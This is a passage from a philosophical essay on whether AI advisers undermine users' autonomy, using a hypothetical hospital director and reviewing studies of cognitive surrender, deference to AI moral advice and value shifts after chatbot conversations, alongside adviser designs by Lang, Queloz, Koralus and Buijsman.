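These figures, including the absence of distorted value judgments, are less useful to historical theorists, because the method could detect harm only if the user noticed it and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed over a year of advice, and who liked the new ones, would have no reason to complain. On Christman's account, her autonomy depends on how she would react if she learned how the change came about, and nobody had told these users.

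A person can also fail to notice that an action doesn't fit her intention. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that let earlier conversations override a user's current instruction. In an experiment with 360 people, some received a letter suspending an arrangement, although the instruction was to cancel it. Three-quarters of them sent the letter, including eleven who said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. No account has to treat those eleven as having decided to suspend the arrangement. Mara doesn't have this problem, because her adviser carries out her orders faithfully.

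Users' approval is even harder to interpret than their regret. *Who's in Charge?* examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms of harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but much lower when they had visibly acted or judged against their own values.

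So people often approve of an exchange that has misled them, as we should expect if endorsement and contact with reality are different things. But a thumbs up is weak evidence of endorsement in Frankfurt's sense, since a user might enjoy a conversation while wishing she could stop having such conversations.

### Which adviser people want

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, came closer to Frankfurt's question by asking people which adviser they would choose. The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One recommended the option that fit the participant's values and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option but argued from a competing value. The third argued from the participant's values but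 recommended the opposite.

In one dilemma, the person asking for advice has to choose between attending a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. A participant who ranked caring for friends above achievement would see one adviser recommend the party because going would show that she cares, and another recommend it because going would help her reputation. The dissenting adviser would recommend staying at home, arguing that she would sustain the friendship better by not overextending herself.

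Participants chose the dissenting adviser 40 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the one that agreed with them on everything and 29 per cent for the one that shared only their conclusion. They seem to have liked hearing the other side in terms they already accepted. These figures don't establish that people care more about an adviser's reasons than its conclusions, which would suit Watson, who cares whose values supply the ranking. The adviser that agreed on everything also argued from participants' values, yet it did hardly better than the one that shared only their conclusion. Park and colleagues also inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire without asking which option people preferred, so some participants may have chosen the "dissenting" adviser because it recommended what they wanted to do.

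The preference disappeared when participants picked advisers for new tasks without seeing what each would recommend. They could now refuse help altogether, and did so in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, 27 per cent of those about who should draft a message for them to review, and 38 per cent of those about who should act for them.

These refusals come closer than anything else in these studies to measuring second-order volitions, since a person who refuses doesn't want the AI's judgment to determine what happens. Most participants were happy to consult an AI, but many fewer wanted it to act for them. Mara's situation falls between the two, because she consults her adviser and then nearly always does what it recommends. Someone in her position could welcome the advice without ever having considered whether she wants to follow it nearly every time. The choices were also hypothetical,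 so they don't show how people would feel about an adviser after using it.

### Wrong answers and bad reasons

Reversing the adviser's recommendations tested whether Mara could tell good advice from bad. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a similar test with real people, in three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. They took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each suggest a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

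Shaw and Nave studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* contrasts this with using a tool such as a calculator to assist one's own reasoning. In one experiment with 359 people, participants reportedly followed the AI's answer 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong.

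If those figures are correct, the participants' own weighing did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. If an adviser were wrong ten times in a hundred, people who followed it at these rates would accept eight of the ten wrong answers and reject about seven of the ninety right ones. Fewer than a quarter of their rejections would catch a mistake. A director who rejected eight in ten bad recommendations would be a far better check on her adviser than these participants were.

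This is evidence about receptivity, and it counts against the claim that such people govern their answers well by themselves. Whether it also counts against a process that includes the AI depends on how we describe the mechanism. The puzzles also differ from Mara's decisions because each has one correct answer and the participants had no relevant expertise to defend. A hospital director with years of experience might notice a bad argument about staffing more often than a volunteer notices a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle.

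Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied problems without an agreed answer. In their first study, 189 people in Britain read six dilemmas between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. An AI had written short arguments for each side. Some participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate.

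On a 100-point scale, participants who read the selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish option than those who read the altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher rather than an AI made no detectable difference to this effect, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. If people scrutinize an expert's arguments no more than an AI's, poor scrutiny alone can't make relying on AI different from relying on an expert.

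A second study, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's record matters. Participants first asked an AI, AdviceAI, for help with everyday problems. The researchers had instructed it to give some of them useless advice. When one participant asked how to handle a group project in which others weren't contributing, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the bad version −33 on average and the good version 38. Everyone then read a sensible-sounding argument about one of the moral dilemmas, which they believed AdviceAI had just written. Across all groups, answers moved by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point scale, and the researchers found no sign that people gave the bad adviser's argument less weight.

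In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, these people were receptive to a reason for distrusting the adviser but didn't react to it. A more charitable reading is that they judged the final argument on its merits and were right to ignore who made it, since coming from a bad adviser didn't make it worse. Their opinion of the bad adviser rose from −33 to about zero after they read it.

The third study makes this reading harder to accept. AdviceAI gave good reasons for its recommendation, patently absurd ones or none. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, though absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI one response at a time, as long as the response seems good enough. This explains the "not blindly" in their title. Their conclusion is also compatible with the puzzle results, because a wrong answer to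 a puzzle, unlike an absurd argument, can look sensible.

People who reject only absurd advice are like the concert-goer who can see that $5 million is too much for a ticket. They meet a low standard of responsiveness, but their failure to distinguish good reasons from no reasons suggests that they wouldn't meet a higher one. Mara's conviction that the ward should close is therefore less reassuring, because she might only have found nothing obviously wrong with the case for closing it.

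The participants had nothing to lose by moving a slider about a stranger's laptop, so they had little reason to think hard. They also could not consult anyone else, which most people would do before a serious moral choice.

### Priorities that shift without a recommendation

A person might scrutinise every recommendation well and still end up with different priorities. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether people's priorities can change even when an AI makes no recommendation. Their experiment is the closest existing evidence on influence without manipulation.

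Two hundred adults in the United States each worked through three dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when his partner wants to stay. For each dilemma, they wrote advice to the person facing it and completed a questionnaire about their own values. For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first spent up to ten minutes discussing it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other fifty instead read a fixed, AI-generated text that restated considerations already in the dilemma.

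The questionnaire described people with various values, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each person resembled them. Rahman and colleagues then calculated how much more weight each participant gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, than to social ones, such as security and concern for others. Before the conversation, all the groups leaned towards social values. Compared with the group that read the text, the ChatGPT group then moved 0.43 points towards personal values, the Claude group 0.38 and the Gemini group 0.31. These are moderate effects, between about a third and a half of the normal variation between people. The shift came mainly from participants giving more importance to their own success. Their concern for others, measured without adjusting for their overall ratings, hardly fell.

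The differences had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. Sessions usually took about half an hour, so the shift was brief.

Participants rated all three models favourably, including for intelligence, trustworthiness and the quality of their responses. These ratings didn't predict whose values had shifted, although the sample was too small to rule out a weak connection. A favourable rating is therefore poor evidence that an adviser hasn't changed someone's priorities. It isn't evidence that participants endorsed the shift either, because they learned only at the end that the study was about changes in their values.

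The advice that participants wrote also bears on whether Mara would be giving her own reasons at a public meeting or repeating the adviser's. Participants used more words and ideas from their own conversation than from another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, but the researchers found no sign that participants' advice became more alike. What people took from the AI depended partly on what they had asked it.

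The people who talked to an AI spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read the text, and the extra thinking alone might have caused the shift. The model was told not to recommend anything, but it may still have hinted at an answer. The researchers didn't score which option people advised, so we don't know whether the shift changed any of the advice.

Even so, a priority that disappears by the next task looks like one of the passing desires that Watson doesn't count among a person's values. But Mara consults the adviser before every serious decision and often signs the same evening. If each conversation changed her priorities for just an hour, she could give every order under the influence of priorities she doesn't hold at any other time, and a survey of her values at the weekend wouldn't detect the change.

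The speed of the recovery matters to historical theorists. Mele disqualifies a value only if the person can't shed it, and these participants shed theirs without trying. On Christman's account, it matters how they felt about the shift once they understood how it had happened, which the researchers didn't measure. The experiment also doesn't show whether many short shifts in the same direction would add up to a lasting one, as Mara's twelve small changes did. The shifts might equally weaken as a person got used to the adviser.

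### Why no result decides between the accounts

Each of these studies measures something relevant to at least one account. Regret and refusals to delegate bear on endorsement. Accepting wrong answers and trusting an adviser with a bad record bear on reasons-responsiveness. Shifts in people's priorities bear on Watson's account and on the historical ones. But the studies can show only whether someone meets a condition. They can't settle which account is right, because the philosophers disagree about which conditions matter.

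Suppose a participant in Rahman and colleagues' study talks with Claude for ten minutes and then advises the man to take the better-paid job. We could learn that she stands by her advice, that she would have noticed if the partner had been seriously ill, and that she would be dismayed to discover how her priorities had changed. Frankfurt and Christman could accept all three findings and still disagree about whether the priority behind her advice was her own.

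Evidence can count against an account indirectly, by showing that most people who take ordinary expert advice fail one of its conditions. The first study by Landes and colleagues provides some evidence of this kind, since a human expert's advice influenced people as much as an AI's did. A reasons-responsiveness theorist who required that people be persuaded only by good arguments might have to conclude that few of us make our own moral choices, unless she treated the requirement as part of an ideal, as O'Shea does.

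None of these studies measured several accounts' conditions for autonomy in the same people, so we don't know how often the accounts would lead to different conclusions about an actual person. A longer study could measure this.

### A study that would separate the verdicts

In a hypothetical study, 600 people award small grants to local charities. Like Mara, they regularly have to choose between helping more people in a town and fewer in a remote village. For six months, a randomly chosen half discuss every application with an honest AI adviser that gives its reasons. The other half receive the same facts in a written briefing.

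Each month, the researchers ask everyone how many more people a grant would have to help in the town before they would turn down the village. They ask at least three days after the last consultation, so that they don't mistake a half-hour shift for a lasting change. They also ask a few times straight after a consultation. If someone's answers change only then, her new priority is temporary, and Watson wouldn't count it among her values.

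The researchers test responsiveness by including practice applications, some of which come with mistaken but well-argued recommendations. They count how many of the mistakes each person catches. Because the applications are only for practice, no charity loses money as a result of the experiment.

After six months, the researchers ask the people with an adviser whether they stand by their recent awards and whether they want its recommendations to keep influencing them. The researchers wait until after these questions to show all participants how their priorities have changed, with the cases and arguments that came up along the way. Someone other than the adviser prepares this history. Participants think it over for a week, talk to people who don't use the adviser, and then say whether they reject the change. The question should be as demanding as Christman's later conditions, so surprise alone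 doesn't count as rejection. Those who reject the change try to return to their old priorities, and the researchers measure their priorities again two months later.

Some people might defend any change they believed they had made. To check this, the researchers could show a small group somebody else's history instead of their own and tell them the truth afterwards. If people accepted a change they had never made as readily as a real one, their acceptance would be weak evidence of their values.

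The table gives the verdicts on awards that four people made with changed priorities before they saw how they had changed.

| What the study finds | Frankfurt | Fischer and Ravizza: her weighing alone | Christman | Mele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to follow the adviser, catches most mistakes, rejects the change and goes back | Hers | Hers | Not hers | Hers |
| She wants to follow the adviser, catches most mistakes, rejects the change but can't go back | Hers | Hers | Not hers | Not hers, if the change bypassed her judgment |
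| She wants to follow the adviser, misses most mistakes and accepts the change | Hers | Not hers | Hers | Hers |
| She wishes the adviser didn't move her, catches most mistakes and accepts the change | Not hers | Hers | Hers | Hers |

The study could show how many people are in each row, though not which column is right. Suppose the priorities of 200 people with an adviser change, and 150 of them stand by their awards before they see the history. If 30 of the 150 reject the change after seeing it, Frankfurt and Christman disagree about those 30 and agree about the other 120. If only two reject it, the disagreement seldom matters in practice.

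The people who received only written briefings are a useful comparison, because six months of awarding grants would probably change their priorities too. If just as many of them look back and reject how they have changed, then on Christman's account the adviser has not damaged autonomy beyond what the job itself does.

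## What each account would require of an AI adviser

Mara's adviser could do much of what the researchers do in the hypothetical study, though theorists would disagree about where it should start.

An endorsement theorist would have the adviser find out whether Mara wants this kind of guidance. On Frankfurt's account, it would ask whether she wants its recommendation to move her or only wants the facts. On Watson's, it would ask how much extra driving she would accept for each life saved before giving its own figure. If she has a standing policy of deferring, it should know the policy's exceptions and tell her when one applies. It should also notice signs of estrangement. If Mara starts writing "the system wants the ward closed" where she used to write "I've decided", or keeps sending her deputy to explain her orders, the adviser should ask her about it. It should ask in a quiet week, because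 a director who has just had a success will be pleased with almost any arrangement. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note, similarly imagines developers training recommender systems to serve people's considered values instead of holding their attention.

A reasons-responsiveness theorist's requirements depend on whether she counts the adviser as part of Mara's way of deciding. If she tests only Mara's own weighing of reasons, the adviser has to keep Mara able to recognize reasons against its recommendations. It should move the twelve-week snow closure from the appendix to the first page and state which facts would reverse its advice. It could also use Mara's own values to argue against its recommendations, the approach participants liked best when Park and colleagues let them compare advisers' replies.

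If the theorist tests the joint process, only its overall reliability matters. If Mara would reject eight in ten bad recommendations, a second, independent AI that rejected nine would be a better check, and it would never get tired. Replacing her scrutiny with that AI's would make the process more reliable, but she would then just sign whatever the second AI let through. Anyone who wants her to govern the decision therefore has to require more than reliability.

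A historical account would require the adviser to show Mara how her values have changed and leave her free to reject the change. To do this, the adviser needs a record of her original values. Suppose that closing the ward would add an hour's driving and save three lives a year elsewhere. At her original limit of twelve minutes' extra driving per life, three lives justify thirty-six minutes, so the ward stays open. At her present limit of sixty minutes, they justify three hours, so the ward closes. If the adviser showed her both results, Mara would see that the decision depends on a change in her, not on anything about the valley. Mele's account also requires that she be able to go back, so the adviser should use the old limit whenever she asks, without arguing her out of it each time.

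### When Mara tells it to stop

Suppose the adviser does all this, and by the second winter Mara is sick of it. She says the opposing arguments make her doubt decisions she has already thought through. She tells the adviser to send one page with a recommendation and nothing about her past priorities. She still wants this after a week's holiday.

On an endorsement account, the adviser should comply, because this is how she wants to make decisions. A reasons-responsiveness theorist would worry that she will now miss more bad recommendations. If the shorter file means that she rejects only three in ten of them instead of eight, more than three times as many will become orders. A historical theorist would point out that three years of advice may have produced her wish not to look back, and that if the adviser complies, she is unlikely to find out whether it did.

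The adviser can't satisfy all three. It should probably send the one page, since Mara is the principal and refusing would mean choosing a theory of autonomy for her. But it can first tell her what she is giving up and ask her to name a date to reconsider. It can also keep the record up to date without sending it, so her deputy can show it to her if she ever wants it.

### Co-reasoning and the anchoring problem

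An adviser that keeps a record of someone's values needs a way to respond when she disowns them. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, designs a personalised adviser to address this difficulty. It would help its user live better by her own standards, and Lang contrasts it with generic advisers that always defend a built-in creed, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism.

The adviser would first learn about its user from questionnaires, interviews and perhaps records of her behaviour. It would then build two models, one of the person she is now and one of the person she wants to become. When she asked a question, it would give the answer most likely to bring her closer to being the person she wants to become. Lang imagines a traveller whose host offers her a meat dish. If she aspires to be a strict vegetarian, the adviser would remind her of that.

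But she might reply that she has no such aspiration. The adviser could "drop anchor" and keep to its model, but it may ignore a real change of mind. Or it could "chase the horizon" and accept whatever she now tells it, but it may help her make excuses. Lang calls this the anchoring problem. The model may have been wrong, she may have changed, or she may still hold the ideal and deny it because living up to it is hard. If she is sincere and knows herself, the adviser can easily tell the first two apart by whether she says she never held the ideal or no longer does, but someone making excuses can say either too.

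Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", a continuing discussion in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. The adviser expects the user to keep a value unless something has changed. If she adopts a new one, she must give grounds for thinking that she really holds it, but she doesn't have to prove that it is right. A sudden, large and poorly explained change requires stronger grounds than a small one with a clear motive. The adviser must also explain its doubts in a way that accurately reflects how it works. It never overrules her, but it may decline to update its models until the discussion supports doing so. Feeling that she has betrayed herself suggests that she still holds the old ideal, while feeling estranged from that ideal suggests that she has moved on.

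This is mainly an endorsement account, since the advice serves the person the user wants to be. But Lang limits what she can endorse. He argues that nobody can coherently use personalisation to submit to a dictatorial assistant, much as Mill thought nobody could freely sell himself into slavery. His account might therefore not support the Mara who gladly defers about everything. Lang also uses estrangement differently from Christman. If Mara felt estranged from her old, sentimental self, Lang's adviser would treat this as a sign that her new ranking was genuine. Christman would still ask whether she could accept how she came to hold it.

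The rule about explaining changes works badly for the Mara whose limit rose by four minutes at a time. Each increase was small and had a clear motive, so the adviser would have accepted all twelve with few questions. It would have interviewed her at length if she had jumped from twelve minutes to sixty in a week. Lang knows that values can shift too gradually for anyone to notice. He calls his norms rudimentary, and he could add one that requires the adviser to compare Mara's answers with those she gave in the first month.

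### Lang's exchange with Queloz

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz has criticised personalised advisers on two grounds. The first, a theme of his *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), is that values don't form a system from which anyone can extrapolate. The second, which Lang quotes, is that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Even if a model perfectly predicted how Mara would rank the valley's access, she would still not have ranked it herself. Lang agrees, but answers that co-reasoning leaves the decision to the user, so this second objection applies only to advisers that tell people what they aspire to.

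Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, describes an imbalance of power in co-reasoning. The user and the AI adviser may follow the same rules, but only the adviser has perfect recall. If they disagree about what the user values, the adviser can always reply that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions". The user may find this hard to resist even if the adviser is wrong.

Lang (2026) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist. If thirty of your closest friends and relatives told you that your present mood was out of character, or your diary showed a similar pattern, you would be right to take that seriously.

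This is a good answer for someone who has just begun to use an adviser. It is weaker for Mara, because her adviser helped to produce the pattern. Suppose she followed its recommendation 120 of the 132 times. Those decisions are poor evidence of what she values independently of the adviser, and she could learn more from the other twelve. Thirty friends would also have seen her in different settings and could disagree among themselves, whereas one adviser selected and classified all 132 cases.

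Queloz proposes three political constraints on such advisers. Preventing domination should come first, the public should be able to contest the norms the advisers follow, and the advisers should recognise civic burdens that nobody can turn into a personal project. Lang accepts the first two, with some reservations about democratic control. He rejects the third because an adviser that pushed a political outlook would no longer be personalised. He also argues that outsiders could hardly interfere with an adviser that takes in information only from its user, though he admits it would be hard to verify that a company had built it that way.

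A related objection to co-reasoning itself is that an adviser shapes the answers by choosing the questions. Lang suggests that the adviser might ask someone who finds her ideals too demanding whether she has risen to the occasion before. She will then remember her successes. If it asked when those ideals had made her miserable, she would remember other things. Lang raises this problem for a rival design, "Socratic" AI that claims to favour no values, by asking what would determine its questions.

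Lang replies that some influence is unavoidable and even necessary, since an adviser that didn't affect its users would be no help to them. He is concerned with how it influences them. By default, it should write plainly and state facts in the least biasing way it can, though users could choose another style. Lang would also consider disclosing the theory behind its questions, which he takes from the philosopher Agnes Callard's work on aspiration. Disclosure would help a little, but Mara could know that her adviser was "Callardian" and still not know what it hadn't asked. She is also at high risk by Lang's own list of factors, because she consults it constantly and has mostly stopped phoning people who might disagree.

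Nobody has tested any of this, since Lang offers a design argument and not a working system.

### Koralus on inquiry instead of persuasion

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, is less willing to accept that influence is unavoidable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses a similar claim to defend "nudges", which steer people by changing how a choice looks without removing any options. Koralus replies that people would make many choices the same way however the options were presented. Even if every choice is presented in some way, nobody has to design the presentation to steer people, just as the uncharted Amazon isn't a work of garden architecture. He doesn't want people to refuse AI's help, because they may then find life too complicated to act effectively, but he also doesn't want that help to become "autocomplete for life".

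Koralus takes philosophical conversation as his model. Rhetoric changes people's views for some practical purpose, whether or not it brings them closer to the truth. A philosopher's question can change a person's view and still leave it her own, because she answers it using her own judgment. Suppose she thinks that knowledge is justified true belief, and someone asks her whether a man knows the time if he looks at a stopped watch that happens to be right. Most people conclude that he doesn't, and so they begin to doubt the definition. Koralus holds that this change of mind is their own, whether they thought of the example themselves or heard it from a philosopher.

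He describes the goal as "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A person's judgment is in equilibrium if she would keep it whichever questions she took up from an appropriate range. She must respond to the questions that arise, but she doesn't have to go through them all, which would paralyse her. In his example, a man in a hurry uses an app to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would order the same after long reflection. If the app shows him what is most popular in the area, he may order that instead for fear of missing out, and this choice probably wouldn't survive reflection.

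The AI would need to know which questions are appropriate. Koralus calls these an "inquiry complex", meaning the questions that a community of truth-seekers thinks anyone with a serious view should be able to face. Like a good philosophy tutor, the AI would make sure that the user has faced the main questions, and wouldn't count it as a failure if they still disagreed at the end. Koralus adds conditions to protect the user, including privacy, control over their own system, and a market in which different systems and sets of questions compete.

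His proposal is closest to a reasons-responsiveness account, because it tests whether a judgment would change under challenge. But the person answers by her own standards, so the test resembles the responsiveness to one's own reasoning that Christman and Mele require. It takes little account of a person's history. Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed, could answer every question about her new life with complete conviction, and so might be in perfect equilibrium.

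The proposal would help Mara with one weakness in her adviser's advice, which missed her predecessor's unwritten promise to the valley. If midwives, union officials and other directors had built up a list of questions to ask before closing a ward, it would probably have included whether anyone had promised to keep the ward open. Mara could then have phoned her predecessor before she signed.

Somebody still has to choose which questions Mara hears. Koralus says a tutor's own view guides this choice, and he grants that asking questions doesn't by itself protect autonomy, since sophists ask them too. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor’s Colloquium on AI Keynote Lecture*, he adds that only the aim of the conversation distinguishes a philosopher from a sophist, not any fixed sequence of questions. He then asks whether AI might need some autonomy of its own to preserve ours, because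 only a truth-seeker can share the philosopher's aim and truth-seeking requires autonomy. But an adviser with that much independence might insist on a question Mara had told it to drop, which would revive the conflict over the one-page file.

The adviser's aim may well determine whether it is manipulating Mara, but even a sincere adviser can influence her. It could ask ten questions about survival rates and one about the road only because its studies were about survival rates. When Rahman and colleagues instructed AI models not to recommend anything, participants' priorities still shifted for a short time. Mara also can't observe an adviser's aim.

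Koralus's idea of equilibrium answers the objection better than his appeal to aims. Mara could reconsider the closure using a second set of questions from the head midwife, or the same questions in reverse order. If she changed her mind, her first judgment wasn't in equilibrium, and if she didn't, she would have some evidence that the choice of questions hadn't settled the matter. The second set has to come from somewhere else, so comparing sets of questions would protect her more than her adviser's good intentions. *Self++* (2026), a framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, would also let users edit the goals and weights behind the advice, decline a line of reasoning and ask for alternatives. That would give Mara more control, though she might never think to ask for a missing question.

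Most of this still rests on argument. Koralus cites an experiment in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but a skilled sophist might achieve that too. HAI Lab, which he founded at Oxford in 2024, has released software that models his theory of reasoning. The lab is working with a Google DeepMind engineer on a system to supplement Oxford tutorials, and is still investigating whether language models can ask the right questions. Its paper *The Inquiry Complex* describes a project to find out whether such sets of questions can be captured in a useful form. Some evidence comes from teaching. *Scaling Socratic Dialogue with Generative AI* (Lee, Yilmaz Soylu and colleagues, 2026) reports that students' reflections suggest an AI's Socratic questions kept them engaged. But a student's engagement with a lesson is very different from a director's control over her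 decisions.

### Warnings, separate roles and friction

Buijsman and colleagues begin with the more ordinary problem that people who use AI for skilled decisions often can't tell when it is failing. You can see that a shovel is broken, and a radiologist can see that a patient has breathed during a scan, but an AI's wrong answer usually looks just like a right one, so users don't feel the doubt that would make them stop and think. The popular techniques for explaining AI outputs have so far done little to help people reject wrong ones. Those techniques differ from the arguments that Mara reads, but their failure is another reason not to assume that an adviser protects her just by giving its reasons.

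To protect competence, Buijsman and colleagues propose warnings when a case is unlike the system's training data or when the system may have ignored something relevant. Their example is NarxCare, which predicts whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted. It can count painkillers the patient bought for a pet, so a supporting system could point out which prescriptions came from a vet. Mara's adviser could similarly warn her that few hospitals in its studies were on roads that close in winter.

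They also recommend giving people and machines separate tasks, because people are bad at watching for rare mistakes. In one study they cite, consultants' problem-solving was 23 per cent worse when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. By contrast, a Swedish study of breast cancer screening replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI that worked independently, and sent patients for further tests if either raised a concern. This saved a great deal of work and detected cancer better.

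Mara could try this by reaching her own view of the ward before she reads the recommendation. Suppose the adviser misses one in ten decisive reasons to keep a ward open, and Mara, with six weeks and two analysts, misses two in ten. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss the same reason only two times in a hundred. That rises to ten in a hundred if she has learned to look where the adviser looks, and so misses everything it misses. Buijsman and colleagues also suggest regular practice without AI, as pilots practise without automation, which might help keep her judgment separate.

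These measures suit a reasons-responsiveness account. For authenticity, Buijsman and colleagues adopt a historical condition, that a person should at least be able to notice that her values have shifted. Otherwise she can't judge whether the change fits who she is. They describe an experiment in which people wrote about social media with the help of a biased AI assistant, and afterwards tended to share the opinion it favoured. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched the opinion they already held, and 30 per cent when it didn't. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they did the next task without it.

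Their remedies are "positive friction", or deliberate interruptions that make people reflect, and systems that adapt to the user's values instead of making her adapt to theirs. The second could make the first more necessary. If people rarely notice a bias they agree with, Mara would find it especially hard to notice the influence of an adviser that had adapted to her. The anchoring problem also returns, because the adviser would be adapting to priorities it had helped create.

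Friction is open to the same objection as questioning. If the adviser makes Mara pause before closing a ward but not before selling a building, it influences which decisions she worries about. Buijsman and colleagues don't answer this objection. Separate tasks avoid some of it, because Mara would form her view of the ward before the adviser asked her about it, but the questions it had asked over the previous three years would still influence her.

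Buijsman and colleagues say that evidence for the warnings is lacking, that they know of no results on AI-specific training, and that friction needs more study. Separate tasks have better support, but the screening study concerned a question that further medical tests can help to answer. No such test could show whether Mara had given the valley's access the right weight.
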